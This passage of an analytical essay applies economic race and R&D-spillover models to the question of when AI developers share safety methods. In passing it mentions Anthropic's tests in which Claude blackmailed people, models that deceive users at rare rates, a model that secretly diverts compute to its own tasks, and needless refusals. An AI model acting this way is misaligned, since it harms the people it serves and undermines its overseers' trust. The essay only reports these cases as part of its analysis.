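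Suppose two states are tied at level 2, with an enmity of 0.3 and the paper's illustrative values for the other parameters. An attempt with the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the strongest version carries a 22 percent risk, both states use the weaker one, and under the model's rules the race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time. If shared safety research cuts the 22 percent to 15, both states switch to the strongest version, and the race's overall risk rises to about 16 percent. The research would have to cut the strongest version's risk to about 8 percent before the race became safer than it was without the research.

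Stafford and colleagues plot a similar reversal for a race with a leader and a laggard, where overall risk jumps up as the danger of the strongest version falls past roughly 20 percent and again past 17. They assume that the states always settle on the safest symmetric equilibrium, so bad luck in coordinating does not explain the jumps. The jumps are sharp partly because states choose among only two or three versions of the technology, so a small change in danger can make them switch. With a finer choice of versions, risk would probably rise gradually.

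In this model, safety research reduces risk more reliably when enmity is high. States that hate to lose already use their most powerful version, so making it safer reduces the risk, as it does for firms at the performance boundary. When enmity is low, more of the improvement can be wasted or do harm. The draft, marked as preliminary, therefore advises scientists to consider holding back small advances until the research has gone far enough to make powerful weapons much safer. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. In the draft's example, major powers have kept humans in control of autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial advance could persuade governments to give up that control while substantial risks remain.

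This advice concerns states and weapons. A commercial developer can do more than deploy or wait, and its customers may punish it for a dangerous product, a pressure that a state with a dangerous weapon doesn't face.

### How steeply safety gets harder

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe the tradeoff as a *safety tax*, the extra cost of deploying a system that acts on human values instead of an equivalent one that does not. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety:

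p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here, s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, A and B measure how productive its research is, and θ (theta) sets the tax. A higher θ makes it harder to make a system safe as its performance grows. The tax can be zero or negative if only safe systems perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. If a developer then puts four times as much compute into both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 40 percent at θ = 0.5. At θ = 1.5, they fall by almost 30 percent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. The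 researchers checked this and their other claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

A shared safety method could enter these formulas as a higher A, which makes every system safer in the same proportion, or as a lower θ, which makes it easier to keep stronger systems safe. A lower θ would have a lasting benefit, since it could move the industry to the side of the threshold where more resources mean more safety. This is an inference, because Jensen and colleagues leave the sharing of insights between developers to later work. They do find that a modest subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more productive or careful than its rivals can reduce safety. A very large subsidy for one developer increases safety, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can take its time.

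### How much danger a month of delay removes

Gan's model puts numbers on risk compensation. It follows competing labs through a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment, as a rate per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

F is the level of capability, from 0 to 1. The term h(F) is the danger of using a system of that capability, which builds up every month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, which builds up with every increase in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

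A lab that goes slower therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly dangers over the whole takeoff period). In the main scenario, V rises as labs put more of their computing power into capability research, so fast labs would gain the most from slowing a little.

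Racing labs stop speeding up at the point where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. The prize goes to the lab that wins commercial leadership, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The contest sensitivity κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

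The condition comes from one lab's decision to arrive a month earlier. The lab gains r from getting its rewards sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Hurrying adds danger of only V/N, because each lab's systems produce one Nth of the industry's hazard. Setting this added danger equal to the total gain and multiplying by N gives the formula.

With three labs, Gan's values are r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The right-hand side is then about 8.3 percent a month, made up as follows:

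| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.5 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If all the labs followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would accept any month that lowered it by at least 0.0025. They would then cut the share of computing power going to capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. If one lab adopted the rule alone, its rivals would cut their share only to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

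Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 percent research share is an assumption. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would pick 50 percent, so the contest's 7.5 is the remainder after subtracting the other two parts. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and the contest accounts for a little under 1 percent of that.

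### What better safety research does to the race

Gan also varies the *safety yield*, the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research produces. If the yield is 25 percent higher and labs keep their pace, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But because less danger remains, a month of delay is worth less, so labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent and the risk falls only to 66 percent. This response cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to a third at still higher yields.

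Making labs devote more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If every lab raises safety's share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research rises to fill the remaining 75 percent, and the risk falls to 54 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such measures reduce the risk but barely change the incentive to race.

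A disclosed safety method differs slightly from a higher yield because it arrives once, so it adds a fixed amount to S and cuts the danger by the same proportion at every level of capability. Gan does not calculate this case, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If a method cuts the danger by a quarter, it also cuts V by a quarter at every research share, while the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. The table shows the result if all three labs receive a method at the start of the takeoff period.

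| Cut in danger from the shared method | Risk if labs keep their pace | Research share they choose | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 72% | about 75% | 77% |
| 25% | 65% | 95% (the maximum) | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% (the maximum) | 57% |

Sharing a small safety improvement makes the outcome slightly worse than sharing nothing. A method has to cut the danger by about 18 percent before the risk falls below its starting point. After that, every further improvement helps, because labs have no more computing power to move into research. The pattern is close to that of the safety-performance tradeoff model with its boundary on performance. However, the size of the effect depends on how steeply V rises with the research share. In this scenario V rises only from 8.3 to 8.9 percent as the research share goes from 50 to 75 percent, so a slight fall in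 V changes the share a lot. If V rose more steeply, labs would offset less of the safety gain.

The one-off gift does worse than a higher yield because a higher yield also makes each month of waiting produce more knowledge, which gives labs some reason to wait. A method that cuts the danger by 25 percent is worth about as much as three months of ordinary safety research, but it doesn't make further waiting more productive. By this reasoning, sharing tools that speed up safety research would do more to restrain a race than sharing finished safeguards of the same immediate value.

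Less productive safety research does not restrain labs either. When it yields a quarter less than in the baseline, labs learn so little by waiting that they put all they can into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow labs down.

### Publishing capability findings instead

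In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings at once. Once they work from a shared frontier, speed no longer improves any lab's odds, so the 7.5 percent for the contest drops out of the hurdle. Each lab also weighs the whole danger against its own impatience, which removes the 0.5 percent for the hazard externality. This leaves V = r, the condition for the common rule.

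Unlike public capability research, a shared safety method leaves each lab with its own private frontier and the same prize to compete for, while reducing the danger that made the labs cautious. So the labs in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves and slow down when capability research becomes public.

Publishing late or keeping some research private would bring back part of the incentive to race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. A research share of 0.06 percent is practically a standstill, and a real company would have a reason to do more, because it could profit from better models even if its rivals had them too.

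### A safety threshold that rises by itself

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result about safety progress. In their model, two firms face a common *safety threshold*, the level of capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means growing along the threshold at speed g.

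A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than this gain, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing. A leader loses more by slowing down if its rival never does, because the rival's capability keeps growing. Such a leader keeps racing unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α. When λ is between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

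Take α = 2 and β = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, and a hazard of λ = 0.3.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is possible if λ is at least | Racing is possible if λ is at most | Equilibria at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress affects the incentive to race in two opposite ways. It keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which lowers their danger and by itself encourages racing, as risk compensation would predict. It also lets pacing firms grow faster, so they gain less by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first in their model, provided that the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate as firms move further above the threshold.

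Racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, unlike in the last row, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a gentle enough slope. When safety progress is almost as fast as development, racing firms then pull away from the threshold very slowly and face little danger for a long time. In the middle region, better safety research makes restraint possible but does not bring it about, because a firm that slows down benefits only if its rival does too.

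The optimism depends on several assumptions that are absent from the models of risk compensation. Firms can grow without danger, whereas Gan's labs face some danger at every level of capability. Pacing firms use all of any gain in safety progress to go faster, as in risk compensation, but they stay on the threshold, where the risk is zero. Top speed is fixed, so a safety method cannot make a racing firm faster. Firms can also see what their rival does and change speed at any time, so a firm that slows can hope its rival will slow too. Gan's labs, by contrast, choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and cannot react to each other.

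Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include disclosure, but its cutoffs also imply that the effect of sharing depends on the kind of safety method. A method that raises the threshold once lets both firms advance safely to the new level, where they face the same choice as before. A method that makes overshooting less deadly weakens restraint. At g = 0.8, firms can pace without risk when the hazard is 0.3. If a shared method halves the hazard to 0.15, below the cutoff of 0.2, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms then race, and with a constant hazard, a race that never stops eventually ends in disaster. By this logic, methods that widen the range of systems firms can run safely are good to share, but methods that only reduce the harm from overshooting may not be.

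### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Pacing depends on noticing when a rival starts racing, and AI companies often have internal models that are stronger than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a system and deploying it. Only deployed systems earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

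If the hazard is too low to sustain pacing when everything is visible, pacing fails at any delay. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because the lead gained by breaking away isn't worth the danger. In between, provided that the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff at any distance, pacing survives only if the delay L is short enough. In the example with λ = 0.3, firms at g = 0.8 need to see each other's progress fairly quickly, while firms at g = 0.9 do not. Faster safety progress can therefore reduce the need for transparency. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

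Firms in the middle region can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could report on systems before release.

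## When safety also improves the product

In most race models, safety only reduces a developer's performance, as in the 2013 race model, or uses up its resources, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But OpenAI's safe-completion training made the trained model more helpful as well as slightly safer, so a developer would want such a method even if it never thought about disasters.

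Whether a developer would share a safety method that also improves its product depends on where the extra revenue comes from. Some may come from customers who leave a rival, and some from customers who would otherwise have avoided AI altogether. A developer that discloses the method loses the product advantage that draws customers from rivals, but keeps the revenue from new AI users.

### Competing firms that share one model

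*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots save them money but sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency is then fined or loses reputation, and the provider bears none of these accident costs.

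The game has four stages. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee for using the model. Next, each firm can add safety training with its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

a + b/T^ω.

T is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. It combines the firm's own data with the provider's, which counts for less because it is not specific to the firm's task. The constant b is the accident cost that more data can reduce, and ω (omega) sets how quickly that cost falls as T grows. At ω = 1, doubling T halves that cost. The constant a covers everything else.

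If Z is how strongly a firm's profit responds to its cost per unit, and v is the price of a unit of data, the firm collects data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. That happens at

T = (ωbZ/v)^(1/(1+ω)).

Part of Z comes at the expense of competitors. A firm with lower costs sells more, which pushes down the price the others can charge, so the firm gains more than the industry does. The ratio between the two gains is

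(2 + σ(J − 2)) / (2 − σ),

where J is the number of firms and σ (sigma) is the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with ω = 1, for firms that still do some safety training of their own.

| Market | Firm's gain divided by industry's gain | Safety data beyond the level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 15% |
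| 2 firms, σ = 0.8 | 1.67 | 29% |
| 5 firms, σ = 0.5 | 2.33 | 53% |
| 5 firms, σ = 0.8 | 3.67 | 91% |

The firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because each ignores the business its safety takes from the others. This is the reverse of the hazard externality.

The same ratio shows what a firm would lose by sharing. With five firms and σ = 0.5, an improvement is worth 1 to each firm if all of them have it, and 2.33 to a firm if it is the only one that has it. The difference of 1.33 is the product gain. Tsoy does not discuss disclosure, but in this model a firm that has already paid for a safety improvement always earns more by keeping it to itself.

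The firms' extra investment may not be excessive for society. If customers' gains count as well as profits, two firms never invest too much, and five firms do only when σ is above about 0.59. This measure leaves out harm to customers that the firms do not pay for. More competition can also reduce safety, because it leaves each firm with less profit to protect. Going from two firms to five at σ = 0.5 cuts the data behind each product by about 17 percent, although five firms exceed their joint optimum by more than two firms do.

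### Why the provider may do too little

In Tsoy's supply chain model, the provider most resembles a frontier AI developer. Its safety training helps every firm, so the benefit grows with the number of firms. But it earns money from safety only through fees, and its bargaining power φ determines its share of each firm's gain. If φ is one half, the provider pays the whole cost of extra safety data but receives about half of the benefit.

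Suppose the provider charges a subscription, and x units of its data count as only √x units when firms use them for their own tasks. As long as the firms still do some training themselves, the provider collects φ² times the amount of data that would maximise industry profit, which is a quarter if φ is one half. The firms would be willing to pay it to collect more, but nobody does because each firm negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen how much to invest.

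In this range each firm has its own target for T and collects whatever data the provider has not, so the shortfall wastes money on gathering similar data several times but does not make the products less safe. Underinvestment by the provider makes products less safe only when the firms use no other data, which can happen when there are many firms. The provider may then invest too little or too much to maximize industry profit. With five firms, σ = 0.5 and subscription fees, it invests too little if φ is below about 0.43. Fees per use weaken its incentive to invest further.

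Making the provider liable for accidents does not necessarily increase safety investment. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's investment changes. In a brief extension with several providers, Tsoy argues that competition lowers fees but does not change safety investment, provided that firms find it costly to switch providers.

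Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, are less optimistic about how the two levels interact. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model, a specialist adapts it, and the two split the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. Each pays for its own work but gets only part of the return, so each is tempted to rely on the other. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can do less, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the final product can end up less safe than with no rule. A suitable minimum for both can raise both firms' profits, because each can invest without fear that the other will do less.

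Tsoy does not find this backfire, probably because the firms in Tsoy's model already make up any shortfall in the provider's data, so a weak rule for the firms gives the provider nothing new to exploit.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors whose rate falls predictably with more data, and leaves out catastrophic risk. It assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and that an accident hurts only the firm where it happens and slightly helps that firm's competitors. A disaster that harmed everybody would hurt those competitors instead.

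### Arriving first and waiting for a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when firms release a product that may be unsafe. Each of two firms can release its system in the first period or wait until the second. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as its owner releases it, and the owner then pays a liability and withdraws it. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which catches an unsafe system with some probability.

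A firm that waits risks losing market share to a rival that does not, because the first firm to release a safe system keeps more than half the market after the other enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage: early users supply data that improves the system, better internal models speed up the next round of research, and customers find it costly to change providers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to early release. Each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1, tests are perfect, and a firm that arrives first keeps 80 percent of the market. Releasing an untested system therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period. The payoffs below are calculated from the formulas of Choi and colleagues, both for systems whose risks are unrelated and for systems that are either both safe or both unsafe.

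| Payoff to a firm | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait and test | 0.349 | 0.225 |
| The firm releases early and its rival waits | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| The firm waits and its rival releases early | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| Both release early | 0.299 | 0.175 |

When the risks are unrelated, the game is a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both firms release early to "fear of missing out". Identical risks make it a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early.

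Similar technology makes the race worse because the firms' systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. If their risks are unrelated, a firm with a safe system often gets the whole market, even if it came second, because its rival's system has failed. If their risks are identical, the rival's system is safe too, and the firm's market share depends on who entered first. Choi and colleagues think AI is moving toward similar technology, since developers adapt many systems from a small number of base models.

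Firms can also wait when both would earn more by releasing early. Suppose risks are identical, the chance of an unsafe system is 57 percent, a test catches 85 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps only 60 percent of the market. A rival's release is then a better test than any the firm can run itself. If both firms release early, each earns 0.145, and if both wait, each earns 0.136. But a firm that lets its rival go first earns 0.172 while the rival earns 0.118, so neither wants to go first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, though entry is too low only in terms of the firms' joint profit. If a catastrophe would harm society enough and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when both firms wait.

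The firms in this model cannot invest in safety or share methods, and their test results stay private, but its payoffs suggest two ways in which sharing a method could go wrong. The first is risk compensation again, in an extreme form because a firm can only release or wait. Suppose the risks are unrelated and a shared method cuts the chance that each system is unsafe from 55 to 51 percent. Early release then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If both firms release early, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one system is unsafe, whereas no unsafe system reaches the market if both wait and tests are perfect. The second problem is that developers using the same method may have the same blind spots, which moves them towards identical risks. A method that made tests more accurate would not reliably help either, since better tests can make a race more or less likely in this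 model.

### Failures that customers can trace

In both models, a firm can profit when a rival's product fails. In Tsoy's model, firms sell more when a competitor has higher accident costs, and in Choi and colleagues' model, a safe firm takes over the market when its rival withdraws. A simple informal argument that developers have good commercial reasons to share safety research rests on the opposite assumption.

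The argument rests on a difference between two kinds of failure. If a chatbot cannot fix a customer's spreadsheet, a competing company can show that its own chatbot can, and the customer switches. If a chatbot threatens to reveal a customer's secrets, a competitor cannot easily show that its own product is better, because such failures are so rare, and the customer may avoid AI altogether. A customer can also recover from the first failure by trying another product, but nobody could recover from a failure that killed everyone.

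If this is right, a company gains when its rivals are less capable and loses when they are less safe. It therefore has reason to keep capability findings to itself and give safety methods away. It would probably spend too little on developing them, because much of the benefit would go to its competitors through a healthier market. The industry would cooperate more on safety than one might expect but still be less safe than it should be.

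When one company has a safety failure, a competitor can gain some of its customers but lose some of its own who give up on AI. For example, a failure might drive away 20 of a company's customers. If 10 of them move to the competitor and only 2 of the competitor's own customers give up on AI, the competitor gains 8 customers. If 2 move and 10 give up, it loses 8. Tsoy's assumptions resemble the first case, so they predict more safety investment than is best for the industry as a whole. The informal argument describes the second case, so it predicts less. Neither gives evidence on how customers really behave.

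An obvious objection is that much of what companies call safety work consists of deciding which requests a model should refuse, and customers experience a needless refusal as a lack of ability. A competitor can easily demonstrate the difference by showing its model answering a request that the other one refused. The usual reply is that refusals were the main subject of safety research about a year earlier but no longer are. Both points can be true, because the argument depends on the particular method, not on whether a company calls it safety work.

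Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep research secret even if customers never notice it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a company might hold back a method until the public cares more about safety, because announcing it then would attract more attention. The essay presents its account of motives as speculation, but states with confidence that leading companies keep some safety research internal.

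After Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, many news articles vilified Claude. A commenter on the essay thought Anthropic was being punished for being the only company to publish such research. If so, the public did trace the failure to a single company, the one that looked for it. This gives a developer a reason to hide problems it finds in its own model, which is different from hiding a method that fixes them.

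### Three methods compared

Safe-completion training is one way to calibrate refusals better. Its effect on helpfulness is easy to see, since a customer whose question one model refuses can put it to another in a minute. Its effect on safety is much harder to see, because detecting a gap as small as the one OpenAI's reviewers found would take about 1,800 answers from each model, all to requests that touch on illicit behaviour. The product gain is therefore large and visible, and the informal argument would predict that OpenAI kept the method secret, but OpenAI published it. Although one case does not refute the argument, it shows that a product gain does not by itself determine whether a company shares a method, and that its other motives for publishing can be stronger.

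**Detection of rare deception.** Suppose one model deceives its user once in 100,000 tasks and another once in a million. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any deception from the first model and a 1 percent chance with the second. Most customers would see none from either, so a company with a better detector could hardly prove its advantage from customers' experience. The informal argument fits this case best.

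However, low commercial value also weakens the incentive to make models safer. Another commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that customers care about everyday failures but have little reason to reward a supplier for lowering the risk of catastrophe, because each bears only a tiny part of that risk. The commenter compares advertising "10% less existential risk" to promising a tenth of revenue to climate charities. The essay's reply is that the two kinds of failure overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks may be a warning of something much worse, and it also costs the customer money.

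Some detection methods have uses beyond safety. According to a further comment, *scalable oversight*, or techniques that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, also helps make models more capable, so companies probably don't want to publish it by default. Companies lose little by sharing a detector that only catches deception, but they lose more if it also provides a better training signal.

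Training a model to be more reliable can make it much more useful for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so about 90 percent of the time, and customers notice the difference at once. The training may also make the model safer, if the mistakes it prevents include deleting files or acting without permission.

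When safety research also improves the product, the informal argument favours secrecy. Disclosure would give rivals a stronger product, which they could also trust with longer and riskier work. One precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers meant it to make models behave as intended, but it also made the modern chatbot possible, and the income from chatbots paid for more capability research. Bostrom's case for openness about safety methods does not extend to a technique like this.

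### Two questions about any safety method

These cases suggest sorting safety methods by whether they raise sales, either for the developer that has the method or for the whole industry, and by whether customers can tell whose product is safer. The classification below is an inference from the models and arguments above. It covers only a developer's sales, not whether the fall in shared risk outweighs a lost advantage.

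| | Customers can tell whose product is safer | Customers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The method raises sales** | Reliability at long tasks; fewer needless refusals. The holder wins customers from rivals and has a reason to withhold. | Prevention of rare failures that make the news. The whole industry keeps its customers, so the holder has a reason to share. |
| **The method does not raise sales** | Strict filters that also block honest requests. The holder would like its rivals to adopt them too. | Protection against catastrophes that customers do not consider when they buy. Sharing costs few sales, but nobody earns much by inventing the method. |

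One method can belong in two places. The helpfulness gain from safe-completion training belongs at the top left, and its small safety gain belongs on the right. Detecting deception belongs at the top right if the deception would reach customers and newspapers, and at the bottom right if it would matter only in a future disaster.

When customers complain about a safety problem, safety can spread without companies sharing methods, because the complaints push each company to find its own solution. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, another LessWrong essay, describes OpenAI and Anthropic both working on untrustworthy behaviour that neither wanted, and expects that a fix at one would put pressure on the other. The essay adds that such pressure doesn't lead every developer to adopt safe practices. Anthropic often presents its published safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta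 published its own 17 months later.

Standard race models describe the bottom row, where safety brings in no money. At the bottom left, a developer with a costly filter has every reason to share the method, since it loses nothing when a rival installs the filter and may even gain. But the rival has no commercial reason to use it.

A safety method that gives developers no commercial advantage can also come to provide one. If outside testers measured rare failures on a large scale and published the results by company, customers could tell whose product was safer. Developers would then earn more from safety research and have more reason to keep it secret. Something similar may have happened with self-driving cars, whose buyers already demand safety. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies are reluctant to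 share crash data partly because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

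## The decision to disclose a safety method

Race models leave out the choice of whether to disclose a safety method. But economists have studied for decades when competing firms share research, and several of their results apply to safety methods once the analysis includes the shared danger.

### Research that leaks to rivals

Two firms do research to lower their costs and then compete for customers in the model that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin set out in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Each firm gets part of the benefit of the other's research without paying for it. This part is the *spillover*, β, which runs from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). If a firm does an amount of research x and its rival does x′, the firm's cost per unit is

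c₀ − x − βx′,

where c₀ is the cost without any research. Each further unit of research is more expensive than the last.

The model compares firms that set their research budgets separately with firms that set them together to maximise joint profit. In both cases the firms remain rivals when they sell. Firms that set budgets together do more research than firms that set them separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below.

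The threshold comes from two effects of the rival's research. It lowers the rival's costs by x′, which takes sales from the firm, and it lowers the firm's own costs by βx′, which adds sales. In this market a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so the net effect is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above one half, each firm's research helps the other on balance, and firms that decide together account for this benefit and do more research. When β is below one half, each firm's research takes more sales from the other than it adds, so firms that decide together do less.

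The table applies the formulas of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin to a market with invented values.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, competing | Research per firm, cooperating | Fall in unit cost, competing | Fall in unit cost, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
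| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

When two competing firms' research results all leak to each other, each firm does half as much research as when nothing leaks. Their costs still fall by the same amount, because each firm uses the results of both. By this logic, a rule that required developers to publish their safety methods, but let each decide how much research to do, might leave them no better equipped than before. If the two firms shared their results and also planned their research together, their costs would fall almost three times as far.

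Safety research probably belongs in the lower half of the table. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little of it because it has large upfront costs and, since it consists mostly of ideas, is prone to spillovers. One suggested remedy is compulsory insurance through an insurer that the AI companies own jointly, which would in effect push them into joint safety research. The threshold for safety research may also be below one half, because a rival's safety research lowers the common danger even if none of the knowledge leaks. It therefore helps a developer at spillover levels where a rival's cost-cutting research would hurt it.

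In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect spillovers to be larger for general research than for specific development work, and larger between cooperating firms than from those firms to outsiders. If so, a general training principle would spread more easily than the detailed settings of one company's filters.

In this model neither firm controls the leak β, but the same formulas can be used to calculate the effect of disclosing research already done. Suppose each firm in the same market has done 0.2 of research and a fifth of it leaks. Each then earns 0.171 before research costs. If one firm discloses everything and the other discloses nothing more, the discloser's profit falls to 0.130 and the recipient's rises to 0.270. If both disclose, each earns 0.218. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but here there is no common danger to weaken the incentive to withhold.

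### Paying the holder to share

A firm might disclose a safety method if the recipients paid for it. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington studied such payments in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (working paper, 1991; *Journal of Economic Theory*, 1992). In the model, firms in a joint venture start with different amounts of private knowledge and can reveal some or all of it. They then do research separately, each with some chance of achieving the same innovation, and compete to sell. The firm that reveals the most is treated as the leader when payments are set.

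Knowledge in the model is ordered, so the best-informed firm knows everything the others know and has nothing to learn from them. Sharing its knowledge without payment would only strengthen its competitors. The paper mentions the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research venture that companies formed in 1982. The companies were at first reluctant to send their best researchers, perhaps because they feared giving away more than they received.

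The proposed solution is a licence fee that a lagging firm owes only if it succeeds and profits. The fee is a fraction of the innovation's value if one lagging firm succeeds, and the whole value if several do. The leader then prefers to collect the fee and stay out of the market, since competing would drive both firms' profits to zero. If the venture also charges an entry fee to take part in the research and lets the leader limit how many firms do so, it can always achieve both full disclosure and the right amount of research. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that such powers raise antitrust concerns.

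Without entry fees, disclosure is certain if each of N participating firms has at least a 1/N chance of success even with the poorest knowledge. Disclosure can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable. With two firms, the model sets the fee at a share of the innovation's value equal to each firm's chance of success. If that chance is 50 percent, the fee is half the innovation's value and the leader collects it half of the time, so the leader can expect fees worth 25 percent of the value. If the chance is 10 percent, the leader can expect 1 percent. A leader whose rival would almost certainly fail without help therefore does better to reveal only slightly more than the rival knows and try to succeed alone.

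D'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet later modeled the contest as a race over time in *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge* (2000). Two firms try to make the same invention, which belongs entirely to whichever makes it first. Suppose the leader has a 0.4 rate of invention per year and the laggard 0.1, future profits lose value at 5 percent a year, and the invention is worth 1. Their formulas give the leader an expected payoff of 0.73 and the laggard 0.18. If the leader discloses everything, both firms work at the rate of 0.4 and each expects 0.47. The laggard gains slightly more than the leader loses because the invention arrives sooner. Neither firm is worse off if the laggard pays the leader a fee of between 55 and 61 percent of the invention's value, due only if the laggard wins.

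In one formal race model, suitable fees provably bring about full disclosure even if the laggard does not know how much the leader knows. This result requires that the leader cannot exaggerate its knowledge and that a court can later verify what the leader disclosed. The bargain is also weak, because the total gain to divide is about 0.03.

Safety methods differ from this kind of knowledge in two ways. The gain from sharing one can be much larger, because sharing reduces the common danger in addition to any commercial benefit. But charging for one is harder, because a method that only prevents disasters produces no profit from which a recipient could pay, and its success is the absence of a disaster. Licensing would therefore work best for methods that also improve a product and so bring in revenue, which are the ones developers are otherwise most inclined to withhold. This holds only if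 the holder can find out whether a rival is using its method in training.

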